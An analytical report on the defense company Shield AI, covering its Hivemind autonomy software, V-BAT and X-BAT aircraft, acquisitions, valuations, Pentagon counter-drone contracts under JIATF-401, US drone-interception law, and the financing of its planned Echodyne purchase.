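Engineers call this kind of design deterministic. It ensures that calculations always finish within a specific time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Defense startup Shield AI raises $2B, acquires flight simulation company Aechelon* (2026). The worst case matters more here than the average. A controller that updates 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each update. Software that usually takes one millisecond but once an hour takes 50 would be very fast on average, but would leave the controller without fresh instructions for about five updates. A jet flying at 250 meters per second would cover 12.5 meters in that time.

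Shield AI's account of EdgeOS gives typical delays and message rates but no maximum delay, which an outside engineer would need to check the timing guarantee. The sub-millisecond figure applies to messages inside one machine, not to radio messages between aircraft. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the software's decisions are good.

### V-BAT and the war in Ukraine

Shield AI made two acquisitions in July 2021, starting with Heron Systems, whose software had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in DARPA's simulated AlphaDogfight trials. Shield AI (2021) said the purchase strengthened its work on reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. A week later the company agreed to buy Martin UAV of Plano, Texas, for an undisclosed sum. Martin had about 100 employees and Shield AI about 240, Defense Daily reported.

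Buying Martin UAV gave Shield AI the V-BAT, a surveillance drone about nine feet tall that takes off vertically and then flies like an airplane. It needs no runway or launcher, so it can operate from a ship. When Shield AI (2021) announced the purchase, it said the drone had already served at sea for more than two years and that the US Navy had chosen it over 13 competitors that April. The V-BAT can fly for 13 hours and reach 18,000 feet. Each one costs about $1 million, though the US military usually pays Shield AI to operate the drones instead of buying them. The Coast Guard is one customer, under a contract that Shield AI values at $198 million. By late 2025 the company was building 200 V-BATs a year near Dallas.

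The first V-BATs in Ukraine failed. They could not handle Russian jamming of GPS and radio links, and they did not carry Hivemind, chief technology officer Nathan Michael told Mathews. Engineers spent about eight months adding it. In the summer of 2024, testers used seven jammers for two days to try to bring down a V-BAT. In a second test, the drone flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and spotted a Russian surface-to-air missile system, which the Ukrainians then hit with a rocket. Mathews reviewed Ukrainian documents that recorded both tests as successes. These documents are better evidence than the company's announcements because Ukraine had strong reason to reject a drone that didn't work.

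Shield AI eventually sent at least 16 V-BATs to Ukraine, most of them paid for by European allies. The company claims they flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets. If all 16 were flying, each averaged only two or three missions over most of a year, although a mission can be long. In April 2025, a V-BAT spent two days about 80 kilometers inside Russian-held territory and found two headquarters of drone operators, which Ukrainian forces then struck.

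### Injuries and crashes

The most serious published criticism of V-BAT concerns the safety of the people who handle it. During a Navy test in 2024, a V-BAT tipped over, and a Navy servicemember rushed to catch it, grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. Phone signal was poor, and it took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services. The Navy's investigators found that Shield AI's preflight briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions and that its training for tip-overs included no practical exercises.

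The company replied that an employee trained in combat first aid had treated the man on the spot and arranged his transport to the nearest medical facility. It put a warning on the duct around the propeller, required hands-on training, and later introduced automatic launch and landing so nobody would need to stand nearby. Ryan Tseng called an earlier Forbes article on the accident "sensationalized" and denied that the accident was a sign of a deeper safety problem.

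V-BATs, including those already in the field, stayed on the ground for two weeks, and customers delayed a series of contracts. Shield AI missed its 2025 revenue target by $100 million and blames the accident. Long delays could explain the shortfall, but Tseng also told Mathews that purchasing had been "back to normal" for a long time.

In June 2026, *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (Jeans, 2026) reported V-BAT crashes and another finger injury. A year earlier, Tseng had pointed to new landing gear and warning stickers and told Forbes that the aircraft was "tip to tail, just a radically better airplane." The second injury counts against that assurance and suggests that crews don't always use the automatic system or that the system doesn't remove all the danger.

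### Hivemind on other makers' aircraft

Shield AI licenses Hivemind to other manufacturers and to governments, including those of Singapore and South Korea. By March 2026 the software had piloted 26 classes of vehicle, including boats and ground vehicles, according to Shield AI (2026). The list of aircraft below draws on that announcement, *Hivemind Enterprise*, Shield AI's *From Concept to Combat* (2024) and a June 2026 release from Shield AI (2026) about the defense company Destinus.

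| Aircraft | Maker | What Hivemind did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 | Lockheed Martin | Flew dogfight maneuvers against human pilots in a DARPA program |
| MQM-178 Firejet, a jet target drone | Kratos | Flew 120 days after the project began; later flew two at once |
| MQ-20 Avenger, a combat drone | General Atomics | Flew it partly through the government's standard software interfaces |
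| YFQ-44A, a combat drone | Anduril | Was in flight tests in March 2026 |
| Hornet, an interceptor | Destinus | Took part in a joint strike demonstration in June 2026 |

The tests are good evidence that Hivemind can be moved to an unfamiliar aircraft. Four months from project start to first flight is fast for a jet. The MQ-20 test matters because, if aircraft makers adopt common interfaces, the Air Force can replace one company's software with another's. That would help Shield AI win work on rivals' aircraft but also make Hivemind easier to replace.

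The tests are weaker evidence about combat. Shield AI describes the X-62 dogfights without giving a score. The Hornet demonstration was a strike exercise, so it doesn't show that Hivemind can bring down drones, the job Echodyne's radars support. In December 2025, Mathews pointed out that the work with large contractors consisted of demonstrations and brought in little revenue.

In February 2026 the Air Force selected Shield AI to provide software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, as Singsit reported in *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (2026). In June it awarded a production contract for that software, according to Shield AI (2026). This means much more than a demonstration because the Air Force has decided to buy the software. The avionics maker Honeywell Aerospace has made a less firm commitment. It plans to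 build its own autonomy software with Hivemind's development kit, but Hasson (2026) describes the arrangement as a memorandum of understanding, not an order.

Proving that the software is reliable may be harder than getting it to fly. In *From Concept to Combat*, Shield AI's Alex Burtness wrote that autonomy projects fail at this stage, not for lack of ideas, and that even expensive flight testing can't cover all the conditions an aircraft will meet. The number of flights required supports his argument. To be 95% confident that software fails less than once in 1,000 flights, testers need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure, because the chance of n such flights is (1 − p)ⁿ when the software fails on a fraction p of flights. At the same confidence level, 35 perfect missions, about as many as Shield AI claims for Ukraine in 2025, would only rule out a failure rate above roughly 8%.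 The alternative is to run most of the tests in simulation.

### Sentient Vision and Aechelon

The acquisitions after 2021 gave Hivemind better vision and more realistic simulations. In April 2024, Shield AI agreed to buy Sentient Vision Systems, a Melbourne company with about 50 employees, for an undisclosed sum. Sentient's ViDAR system uses cameras to search for small objects, although a camera's view is normally too narrow for such searches. Brandon Tseng told Beltran that ViDAR can detect a target from "just a couple pixels". If a person needs a boat to be 20 pixels across to notice it and the software needs only two, the same camera can cover a view ten times as wide.

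Beltran says the gain is, at best, from 300 to 2,000 square nautical miles an hour. Tseng likened ViDAR to radar, but a single camera can't measure an object's distance.

Aechelon Technology, which Shield AI agreed to buy in March 2026, makes flight simulators for the US military and its allies. Its software generates the view from a cockpit and can add weather, infrared images and radar data. The Pentagon's Joint Simulation Environment, which the military uses to test advanced aircraft, relies on this software. Shield AI's engineers can use it to test how Hivemind handles a rare event, such as losing GPS in fog near a missile battery, thousands of times without risking an aircraft. These tests depend on accurate simulated sensors. If the real radar produces clutter that the simulated one leaves out, Hivemind may fail on its first flight in ways the tests didn't reveal.

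Prus reports in *Shield AI completes acquisition of Aechelon to integrate advanced simulation* that Shield AI has completed the purchase and that Aechelon continues to serve its existing customers. In April 2026 Shield AI also bought Data Driven Readiness, a tool that scores pilots' maneuvers after a flight. Mike Benitez of Shield AI says in Cushman's *Shield AI acquires post-mission analysis tool to strengthen its autonomy systems* that the company had been considering building such a tool for its AI pilots when this one became available.

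Shield AI and Aechelon did not disclose Aechelon's purchase price. Shield AI was raising $2 billion and planned to use only a portion of it for the purchase. Bloomberg's *Defense Startup Shield AI Nabs $2 Billion at $12.7 Billion Value* (2026) gives $12.7 billion as the value of Shield AI itself, including the money it was raising. Some reports mistakenly give that figure as Aechelon's price.

### X-BAT has not yet flown

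Shield AI unveiled its most ambitious aircraft, the X-BAT combat jet, in October 2025. It is meant to fly about 2,000 nautical miles without a pilot and, like the V-BAT, take off and land on its tail. Wings and control surfaces do little until air flows over them, so a movable nozzle has to balance the jet on its exhaust during takeoff and then tip it into forward flight. The nozzle comes from a 1990s F-16 program, and the engine is a General Electric F110, according to Newdick and Seck (2026), in *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight*.

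As of December 7, 2026, X-BAT had not flown. Shield AI originally planned a flight for 2026. It showed the first full-scale prototype on November 3, as Trevithick reported in *Prototype X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Unveiled* (2026). That month it still expected to fly before the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight*. By early December the company had run the engine at its Kansas site and was preparing for tethered tests. It now expects untethered flight in February or March 2027. Brandon Tseng told Newdick and Seck that he would be happy if the very first flight got two inches off the ground.

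The government is paying for part of this work. On October 8, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Navy had added $150 million to an existing "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that is exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules and often pays for prototypes. The money comes from Defense Exportability Features, a Pentagon program that helps companies design weapons that the government can later approve for export. That suits Shield AI, whose chief executive, Gary Steele, estimated that more than half of its 2025 business was international.

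The company's headline figure for X-BAT is $400 million, but only half of that is government money. Naval Today's *US Navy allocates $150M to advance X-BAT VTOL fighter* (2026) gives the parts:

- August 2026: $50 million from the government and $50 million from Shield AI.
- October 2026: $150 million from the government and $150 million from Shield AI.

Shield AI and its suppliers have put 500 engineers on the project. *X-BAT Accelerating Toward First Flight with New Funding* (Satam, 2026) reports that Shield AI will build and test the jet in Newton, Kansas, and Des Moines, Washington. The Washington site is in the same region as Echodyne's headquarters and factory.

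The company aims to reach a first military capability and start larger-scale production in 2029. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development*, called the timeline extremely ambitious, and the delay since then supports that view. Tseng says changes are a normal part of flight testing, and he expects Shield AI to spend much of 2027 and 2028 building and flying different versions. That schedule leaves little time for a serious redesign if the nozzle or the landing doesn't work.

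### A new chief executive, revenue and valuations

Steele became chief executive in May 2025. He had founded the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, which sold for $12.3 billion in 2021, and then run the data company Splunk until Cisco bought it for $28 billion. Ryan Tseng moved to chief strategy officer, a job that includes acquisitions, and Brandon Tseng remained president. The change came soon after the Forbes article about the accident, but Ryan Tseng said the two were unrelated and that he had proposed it himself. Peter Levine, a board member from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, also said nobody had pushed Tseng out.

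Steele's task was to turn a well-known company into a bigger business. Shield AI took in about $300 million in 2025, short of its $400 million target. Its competitor Anduril had reported $1 billion for 2024. Shield AI forecast that its revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2026, to at least $540 million without Aechelon (Mathews, 2026, *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*). Beltran, citing the New York Times, wrote that the company had once told investors to expect nearly $750 million in sales and $100 million in profit by 2026.

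Steele told Mathews he planned to increase revenue by 70% to 100% a year until it reached $1 billion in 2028. But growing 70% a year from $300 million would produce almost $1.5 billion in 2028, and reaching $1 billion would take only about 49% a year. He also wants Hivemind to supply half of revenue by 2028, up from about 30% in the year to March 2025. Shield AI is private and has not published a profit or loss alongside these revenue figures.

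The workforce grew from about 240 in July 2021 to 750 in April 2024, including Sentient's staff, and 1,200 in December 2025. Its valuation rose much faster:

| Funding round | Valuation | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series F, 2023 | $2.7 billion | $200 million |
| December 2023 | $2.8 billion | $500 million, probably including the Series F |
| March 2025 | $5.3 billion | $240 million |
| Later in 2025 | $5.6 billion | $300 million |
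| March 2026 | $12.7 billion | $1.5 billion, plus $500 million in preferred equity |

The $2.7 billion figure comes from GovCon Wire's *AI Pilot Developer Shield AI Closes $200M Series F Funding Round*. Shield AI was still valued at $2.8 billion when it agreed to buy Sentient in April 2024. The defense contractors L3Harris and Hanwha Aerospace invested in the March 2025 round, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Defense Startup Shield AI Lands $5.3 Billion Valuation* (2025). The $5.3 billion valuation from that round matches the price of Echodyne only by coincidence.

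In March 2025, investors valued Shield AI at about 13 times its revenue target for the year. A year later, after its revenue had fallen a quarter short of that target, they valued it at about 24 times its 2026 revenue forecast. They may have been counting on Air Force orders for Hivemind and on X-BAT, which had yet to fly. In November 2026, investors valued the company, which had begun to call itself Shield, at $28.8 billion in the funding round that accompanied the Echodyne agreement.

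## 2025–September 2026: the Pentagon begins buying counter-drone equipment in bulk

Echodyne's value depends heavily on how many radars the US government buys. For years the military services bought counter-drone equipment through their own programs, and the joint office that coordinated them could not buy any itself. In August 2025 the Pentagon replaced that office with JIATF-401, a task force that can buy for all the services. In September 2026 the task force signed ten contracts worth up to $4.15 billion in total, including one with Echodyne.

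### Drones over bases at home and abroad

On 17 nights in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over or near Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to much of the F-22 fighter fleet. The Air Force moved some of the jets to another base. It did not shoot the drones down, partly because officials thought flying over a base was not enough of a threat to make shooting them down legal. Nobody has publicly identified the operators.

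On January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three Army reservists and injuring more than 40 other people. According to early accounts, the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone that was due back at about the same time. If so, they misidentified the drone, and a longer detection range would not have fixed that.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 small drones. It launched them from trucks it had smuggled into Russia, some of which were more than 4,000 kilometers from the Ukrainian border. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. The US Air Force, like Russia's, parks most of its bombers in the open at a handful of bases.

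Incursions over American bases had become common by then. General Gregory Guillot, who commands US forces in North America, told Congress that the military had recorded about 350 drone detections at roughly 100 installations in 2024. *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) describes hundreds of incursions over several years, some reportedly involving coordinated groups of drones that stayed in the air for a long time. These counts don't separate spies from careless hobbyists, and reports from the public are much less reliable. When people in New Jersey began seeing mysterious lights in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 merited further investigation. Many of the lights were airplanes, legal drones or stars.

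### What JIATF-401 can do that its predecessor couldn't

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the task force on August 28, 2025. He said the threat from hostile drones was growing daily, both overseas and at the border (Olay, 2025, *Hegseth calls for anti-drone task force*). His memo closed the old coordinating office and gave the new director authority to buy equipment and direct access to the deputy secretary of defense (Breaking Defense, 2025). The director can also approve up to $50 million for each development effort.

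The memo, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Secretary of Defense* (2025), makes the task force responsible for drones in the military's Groups 1 to 3, which weigh up to 1,320 pounds and range from hobby quadcopters to the long-range attack drones that Iran and Russia use. The memo also puts the task force in charge of all joint research and testing in this field, but the services keep their own established programs, so a supplier may sell to the task force, a service, or both. The Pentagon will review the task force after 36 months, in about August 2028, a year before Echodyne's contract runs out.

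The war with Iran was the task force's first large test. The task force reported committing $350 million to urgent requests during the first month of fighting (Scher, 2026, *Joint Task Force commits more than $600 million*). It committed another $100 million to mobile equipment for World Cup stadiums and fan zones in 11 cities. National Guard units would operate the equipment, which would go to military bases after the tournament. The remaining $158 million was for Domestic Shield, the Pentagon's program to protect important sites in the United States.

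A commitment sets money aside within an agency before an order creates an obligation. The $608 million is therefore the amount the task force intended to spend by April 2026, and suppliers may have received orders for less.

### The marketplace, shared software and Domestic Shield

The task force opened an online marketplace in February 2026 with about a dozen counter-drone systems. A base commander or federal agency can look up a product, compare test results and place an order under an existing Army contract. This saves most of the time that government buyers normally spend writing requirements, inviting bids and negotiating terms. Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, has said that buyers can receive marketplace orders in less than a month.

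The first four purchases totaled only $13 million (Scher, 2026, *Counter-UAS Marketplace Streamlines Acquisition, First Purchases Total $13 Million*). The buyers included US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and the military's task force on the southern border. They bought radars and other sensors, electronic jammers, and interceptors meant to cause little damage on the ground.

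In March 2026 the task force chose Anduril's Lattice as the common command-and-control program for all these products, under the agreement worth up to $20 billion. Agencies had been using software that couldn't easily exchange tracks. With a common program, a radar at one base can alert a jammer crew from another agency. According to Scher, General Ross, its director, said that the task force's tests had shown the need for a common system and that a visit to Ukraine had confirmed the results.

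Once a company's radar works with Lattice, the company can sell it to every site that uses the software. But its competitors can do the same, and a site can replace one radar with another without buying new software. The marketplace's rules also make it easier to switch suppliers, because they require open interfaces to prevent lock-in. Echodyne will depend on software from Anduril, the main rival of Shield AI, its intended owner.

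The Pentagon distributes much of the equipment through Domestic Shield, a program that the War Department (the Defense Department's newer name) says began as Replicator 2. The task force surveys sites and ranks them by threat, vulnerability and importance to military operations, and the services help set the requirements. Early purchases supported the commands responsible for homeland defense and for nuclear weapons, according to the department's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*.

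### Ten contracts and a $4.15 billion ceiling

The task force signed its ten new IDIQ contracts on September 28, 2026 and announced them the next day. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026) lists the ceilings:

| Companies | Ceiling each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen Control Systems, Digital Force Technologies, DroneShield, L3Harris WESCAM, Napatree Technology, RADA Technologies, SRC | $500 million | $3.5 billion |
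| Echodyne, PVP Advanced EO Systems | $250 million | $500 million |
| SmartShooter | $150 million | $150 million |
| **All ten** | | **$4.15 billion** |

The products include compact radars, long-range cameras, robotic gun mounts and rifle sights, according to *Army Awards 10 Counter-Drone IDIQs Worth $4.2B* (Smith, 2026). Three of the companies (Echodyne, SRC and RADA) are known for radar. Their contract ceilings total $1.25 billion, and Echodyne's is a fifth of that.

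Echodyne's contract lasts 36 months, so even if the government ordered the full $250 million, sales would average about $83 million a year. Echodyne (2026) said the contract creates "a path to acquire" its radars for fixed, portable and moving defenses. Each customer still has to choose Echodyne over the other suppliers and fund the purchase.

The government had obligated about $50 million across the ten contracts when it announced them. DefenseScoop put that at less than one percent of the new awards, but the arithmetic gives:

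- $50 million ÷ $4.15 billion = 1.2% of the ten ceilings.
- $50 million ÷ $7 billion = 0.7% of the limit for the whole series of contracts.

The "less than one percent" figure is therefore correct only for the larger program. If the task force had divided the $50 million equally, Echodyne would have received $5 million, or 2% of its own ceiling. Colonel Tony Lindh, who leads the task force's acquisitions, gave DefenseScoop only the $50 million total.

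Lindh also said the task force had awarded more than $5 billion of the $7 billion and expected to award the rest by the end of October. The $5 billion includes earlier contracts with AeroVironment and CACI, worth about $500 million each. Those two and the ten new contracts total about $5.15 billion. If the $500 million contract for Perennial Autonomy's interceptors also counts, the total is about $5.65 billion, which leaves about $1.35 billion rather than the $2 billion DefenseScoop reported.

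Ross gave reporters one reason for the Pentagon to sign contracts so much larger than its orders. He said a large IDIQ lets a company raise money to build up its inventory, because investors can reasonably expect the government to keep buying. That makes sense for a buyer facing a shortage, but investors carry most of the risk, since they pay for factories and stock before the orders arrive. Echodyne had already opened its factory, and its agreement with Shield AI followed five weeks after the contract.

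The task force signed two days before the end of the fiscal year, a time when Ross said demand had surged. Most of the remaining orders depended on fiscal 2027 money, and Congress had passed only a continuing resolution lasting until mid-December.

### Orders behind the ceilings

Orders published during 2026 give a better idea of demand. In June the task force awarded $13.8 million for equipment on the southern border (Scher, 2026, *JIATF-401 Awards $13.8 Million Contract to Enhance Counter-UAS Capabilities*). In July it placed an $80.5 million order for AeroVironment's Titan detection system (Edwards, 2026, *AV Books JIATF-401 Purchase Order for Titan MS C-UAS*). *JIATF-401 Expands C-UAS for USSOUTHCOM* (Vance, 2026) reports more than $25 million in awards for the command responsible for Latin America. The only source for an early October radar order is a company blog, Nexithon Technologies'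 *JIATF-401 Puts $4.15B of Counter-Drone IDIQs on the Shelf* (2026).

| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Amount | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | Iran war, first month | $350 million | Committed |
| April 7 | World Cup | $100 million | Committed |
| April 7 | Domestic Shield sites | $158 million | Committed |
| April 15 | First four marketplace purchases | $13 million | Purchased |
| June 2 | Southern border, including Echodyne equipment | $13.8 million | Contract awarded |
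| July | AeroVironment's Titan | $80.5 million | Ordered |
| September 17 | US Southern Command | Over $25 million | Awarded |
| September 29 | First money under the ten IDIQs | About $50 million | Obligated |
| October 6 | SRC's Gryphon radar | $10.24 million | Ordered |

Adding up the rows could count the same money twice, because some later orders may have used money that the task force committed in April. SRC's order may also be part of the $50 million, since a contract like this often starts with a first order.

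AeroVironment has done better than the ten newer contractors. Breaking Defense (2026) called a Titan order the first under the company's $500 million contract. If that is the $80.5 million order, the government used 16% of that contract's ceiling almost immediately. Smith lists the order separately from the contract, so the comparison is uncertain.

Nexithon also claims that about $500 million of radar work "had already moved" by October 7. That is hard to believe, because it would be ten times what the government had obligated a week earlier, and a continuing resolution was limiting new spending. The figure also equals RADA's ceiling, so the blog may have counted a ceiling as an order. Nexithon gives no value for any order with Echodyne.

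### Echodyne's other government work

Echodyne often supplies the government through another company, as in the June border contract. DroneShield, an Australian company known for its radio-frequency detectors and jammers, leads that project and combines its own products with equipment from Echodyne, Silentium and Sentrycs. It has nine months to deliver the system to Laredo and the Rio Grande Valley in Texas. According to Scher, as many as 1,000 cartel drones cross the southern border each month for purposes such as drug smuggling and surveillance.

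Scher doesn't break down the $13.8 million among the four companies. DroneShield won a second contract the same day, bringing its total to about $33 million, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DroneShield Wins $33 Million in JIATF-401 Counter-Drone Awards*. That article mentions Echodyne only in connection with the border.

Echodyne's $250 million ceiling therefore doesn't limit its total government sales. DroneShield has its own $500 million contract, and if it sells systems that use Echodyne's radars, those sales count toward DroneShield's ceiling.

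The Air Force's SUADS program, which protects bases from small drones, works the same way. Trust Automation, a California engineering company, won the main contract, worth up to $490 million, and chose EchoShield as a radar for its system. The radar is one part of each system, so Echodyne can expect only a fraction of what the Air Force spends.

Echodyne also has a $14.9 million contract to supply radars for Ukraine. That is much smaller than the Pentagon ceiling, but nearly three times what an equal split of the first $50 million would have given Echodyne. The war may be more useful to Echodyne as a test than as a source of revenue. Ukrainian crews face drones every day, including fiber-optic ones, and they soon stop using equipment that doesn't work. Published results from those crews would help provide the missing independent evidence about EchoShield.

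### Competing radars

SRC, a nonprofit company in Syracuse, New York, is probably Echodyne's closest American competitor for fixed sites. It introduced its Gryphon R1430/R1440 and R1540 radars in May 2025, building on an older model already in military use, according to SRC (2025). By October it had delivered its hundredth R1540 panel. SRC calls the R1540 a "fully active" electronically scanned array, which means it has amplifiers throughout the antenna. These usually make an array more powerful and easier to control than a passive design like MESA. SRC claims the R1540 is accurate enough to aim weapons, but its announcement gives no range or price to compare with EchoShield's.

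RADA Technologies belongs to Leonardo DRS, an American defense contractor that has an Italian parent and merged with the Israeli radar maker RADA in 2022. The Army and the Marine Corps already carry its radars on air-defense vehicles, and a military buyer who has trained crews and stocked spare parts for one radar needs a good reason to change. In mid-October 2026, *Leonardo DRS wins C-UAS sensing contract for Pentagon’s JIATF-401* (Singsit, 2026) reported a contract for Leonardo DRS, probably the one that the task force had already listed under RADA's name.

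RADA's radars operate at around 3 gigahertz, compared with about 16 for EchoShield. The width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. The wavelength is 10 centimeters at 3 gigahertz and 1.9 centimeters at 16, so RADA's radars need an antenna about five times as wide to produce an equally narrow beam. Their signal loses much less strength in rain, which may matter more to a vehicle crew in a wet climate, but a small team that has to carry its radar will care more about the size of the antenna.

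Raytheon's KuRFS, another established competitor, works in the same general band as EchoShield and guides the Army's Coyote interceptors. It is much larger, so it competes with EchoShield mainly in defending big bases. European makers such as Robin Radar in the Netherlands also sell drone-detection radars to American allies.

Demand is high enough to support several suppliers for now. Military Embedded Systems' *Counter-UAS radars, AI as a combat advantage* (2026) described demand for counter-drone equipment at a Paris arms fair in June as "insatiable", and Ross said in September that the military wanted more than the industry could supply. This shortage is the best argument for Echodyne's factory, because it favors the suppliers that can deliver first. It is a weaker argument for a high price over the long run, because SRC and RADA can build factories too.

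### Who may detect or stop a drone

Most ways of stopping a drone are illegal in the United States, although detecting one is mostly legal. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and damaging an aircraft is a felony punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Communications law bans private jamming, and taking over a drone's controls can break laws against hacking. These rules apply even when the drone is trespassing, so a stadium owner who jams one could be in more legal trouble than its pilot.

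Some kinds of detection also carry legal risks. A receiver that reads the messages between a drone and its pilot may violate wiretapping laws, depending on what it captures. In an August 2020 advisory, the Justice Department, the FAA and two other federal agencies concluded that radar, cameras and microphones were less likely to cause problems under surveillance laws because they don't read messages. Echodyne could therefore sell radars to private customers who couldn't legally buy a jammer, though each customer still needed permission to transmit.

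Congress has made exceptions for a few federal agencies. Section 130i of Title 10, the law that Hegseth's memo cites, lets the military track, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain facilities, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. A 2018 law gave narrower powers to the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. Local police had no such authority. If a drone appeared over a stadium, they could look for its pilot, but only a federal team could lawfully disable it. There were far fewer of these teams than events.

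This began to change in 2025. President Trump's executive order of June 6 told federal agencies to restrict flights over sensitive sites, help local governments pay for detection equipment, and expand training. The larger change came on December 18, when Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Part of it, the SAFER SKIES Act, lets state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies disable drones that threaten people, large events, important infrastructure or prisons. Officers must first complete federal training and can use only federally approved equipment.

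The law didn't give these powers to stadium owners, utilities or private guards. A police department has to train its officers and buy approved equipment before it can use the new authority, so sales will probably grow more slowly than the number of agencies that qualify.

### Police, stadiums and airports as customers

Police forces now have a stronger reason to buy radar, because they can act against the drones they track. Before the change, a local force with a good radar could mostly just watch. Money is still an obstacle. Three EchoGuard radars, the minimum needed to cover every direction, would cost up to $150,000 at the older list price, and the department would also have to pay for a camera, a jammer, software and training.

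Congress provided $500 million in grants in 2025 for state and local defenses against drones, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the first half to states hosting World Cup matches and to the Washington area. The Department of Homeland Security also created an office for drones and counter-drone work. In August 2026 the department awarded at least 12 companies places on an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract worth up to $1.5 billion, according to *12 Companies Win Spots on DHS $1.5B Counter-Drone IDIQ* (Smith, 2026). None of this money is reserved for radar. Officials also describe the Pentagon's marketplace as open to state and local customers, which gives them another way to buy equipment.

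The National Football League counted 2,845 unauthorized drone flights near its games in the 2023 season, up from 2,537 a year earlier, although federal rules ban drones within three nautical miles of a major stadium during a game. Most of the pilots are probably fans or hobbyists using ordinary drones, which send radio signals and, under FAA rules, usually have to broadcast their identity and position. A radio receiver can locate both the drone and its pilot, and it costs less than a radar. A stadium needs radar mainly for the rare drone that sends no signal. Such drones are the most dangerous, but a radar is harder to justify in a stadium's yearly security budget than at a military base.

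Even a harmless drone can be expensive at an airport. Drone sightings at London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018 disrupted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers. Steve Willoughby, the acting head of the new Homeland Security office, told Vincent that one drone on an active runway could cause millions of dollars in disruption. An airport can use radar to check whether a reported drone is real before stopping traffic, which could save money even if nobody ever brings a drone down.

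Airports are nevertheless slow to buy. They have to coordinate new detection equipment with the FAA, because a transmitter in the wrong place or on the wrong frequency could interfere with aircraft navigation. Jamming is riskier still, and the FAA has opposed its use by airports that lack explicit legal authority. False alarms are also more disruptive at airports than elsewhere. If a controller stops landings for ten minutes each time the software mistakes a gull for a drone, the radar could cause more delay than the drones do. A radar maker that wants to sell to airports therefore needs published error rates, which Echodyne's brochures don't include.

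## November 5, 2026: the terms, the financing and the price

On November 5, 2026, Shield AI announced that it had signed a binding agreement to buy Echodyne for up to $5.3 billion. It will owe $4.8 billion when the purchase closes, which it expects in early 2027 if regulators approve. The other $500 million is an earn-out, which Shield AI will owe only if Echodyne meets agreed targets. At the time of the announcement, most of the Pentagon's new counter-drone contracts still set maximum spending rather than placing orders.

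Earn-outs are useful when a seller believes in a forecast and the buyer has doubts. The companies have not published the targets or the deadline for meeting them, though the phrase "up to" suggests that Echodyne's owners could get part of the money for partial success. The earn-out is only 9% of the price, so Shield AI takes nearly all the risk that radar sales will disappoint, and the price would still be $4.8 billion if Echodyne missed every target.

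Earn-outs also cause disputes, because the buyer controls the business while the sellers wait for their money. If the target were based on radar sales, for example, Shield AI could put Echodyne's radars into its own products at a low internal price, or move engineers to X-BAT, and the sellers might miss the target. Sellers usually ask for written promises against this. Frankenberg will keep running Echodyne's products, manufacturing and customer relationships, according to Bipsiq's *Shield Announces $2.5 Billion Financing at $28.8 Billion Valuation*, a business site's summary of the announcement. That should at least make Echodyne's results easier to measure separately.

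### Where the $2.5 billion comes from

Shield AI is raising $2.5 billion toward the purchase. The amounts in the table are from Bipsiq. Shield AI has not published the detailed terms, so the table lists the rights such investors normally get.

| Who provides it | Amount | What they are normally owed | Place in line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenders, through JPMorgan Chase | $500 million of debt | Interest, and repayment by a set date | First |
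| Funds managed by Blackstone | $1 billion of structured equity | A set return, sometimes with a right to convert into shares | After the lenders |
| Series H investors, led by Disruptive and Innovation X Capital | $1 billion of new shares | No fixed payment; a share in the company's value | After Blackstone, but usually ahead of founders and employees |

JPMorgan is the "sole arranger" of the debt. An arranger negotiates a loan and often sells pieces of it to other lenders, so the bank may lend much less than $500 million itself.

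Structured equity is a cross between a loan and a share. The investor is promised a return and is paid before ordinary shareholders, but the company can usually postpone payments without defaulting. Blackstone's earlier investment gives some idea of the likely terms. In March 2026 its funds invested $500 million in what Shield AI called "fixed-return preferred equity". They also committed $250 million that the company could draw later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Shield AI to Acquire Aechelon and Raise $2 Billion* (2026), a notice from Blackstone's law firm.

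The order of payment matters most if Shield AI does badly. If X-BAT failed and another company bought Shield AI for $3 billion three years after the purchase, the lenders would first get their $500 million. Blackstone would get about $2 billion next, assuming the $1 billion and the $500 million from March earned 10% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. That would leave $500 million for everyone else, including the Series H investors, who would have put in $1 billion. Employees with common shares would probably get nothing. If Shield AI instead tripled in value, Blackstone would still earn only 10% a year, unless its terms let it convert into shares.

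The debt and the structured equity also add costs that ordinary shares don't. At 8% interest, the loan would cost $40 million a year, and a 10% return on Blackstone's new $1 billion would add $100 million. The combined $140 million would equal about a quarter of the $540 million in revenue Shield AI forecast for 2026, although Blackstone's return might build up unpaid for several years.

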